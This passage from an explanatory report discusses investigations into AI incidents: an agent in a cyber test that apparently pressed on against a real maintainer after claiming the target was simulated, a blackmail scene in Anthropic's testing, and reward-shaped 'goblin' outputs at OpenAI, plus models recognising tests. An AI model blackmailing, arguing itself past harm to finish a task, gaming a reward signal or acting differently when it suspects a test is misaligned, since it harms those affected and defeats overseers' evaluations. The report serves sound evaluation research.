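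Both investigations describe Mythos 5's behaviour much better than they explain its motive. They have largely ruled out an honest mistake about the maintainer, but they have not established whether the model was trying to complete its task, trying to get approval from a grader that rewards completed tasks, or pursuing nothing that deserves to be called a goal.

### Where the answer was recorded

In each case the records were enough to identify what people had decided. UK AISI could list its own mistakes within days of the incident, and Anthropic knew what was in the blackmail scene because it had written it. The records were enough to identify the cause of the behaviour only in the goblin case, because OpenAI had kept the scores its reward signal gave each answer. Anthropic suspected that the blackmail came from text scattered across the internet, for which it had no such record, so it had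 to change the training and see what helped.

The cyber test produced excellent records of what the agent wrote and did. But people wanted to know whether it would have stopped if it had understood that the maintainer was real, and they could learn that only from the replays, not from a transcript of the original run.

Investigators may next turn to the records from training. Anthropic could check whether training favoured models that argue themselves into finishing a task, much as OpenAI did when it looked for goblins, by comparing the scores of answers to the same training task with and without a false claim that the target was simulated. A bad argument is harder to spot than a word, but Järviniemi and colleagues have already had an AI model sort thousands of answers for such arguments. They can't make the comparison because they don't have the scores, and they recommend that researchers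 with detailed knowledge of training take up the question.

Records and replays have not yet settled whether newer models behave better or are better at recognising tests, because every replay is itself a test that a model may recognise. Models also sometimes mistake real use for a simulation, and OpenAI has found signs of this in 0.76% of its staff's use of a recent model. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators count harmful behaviour in a simulation as evidence against a model, even when the model has correctly said that the situation is simulated.
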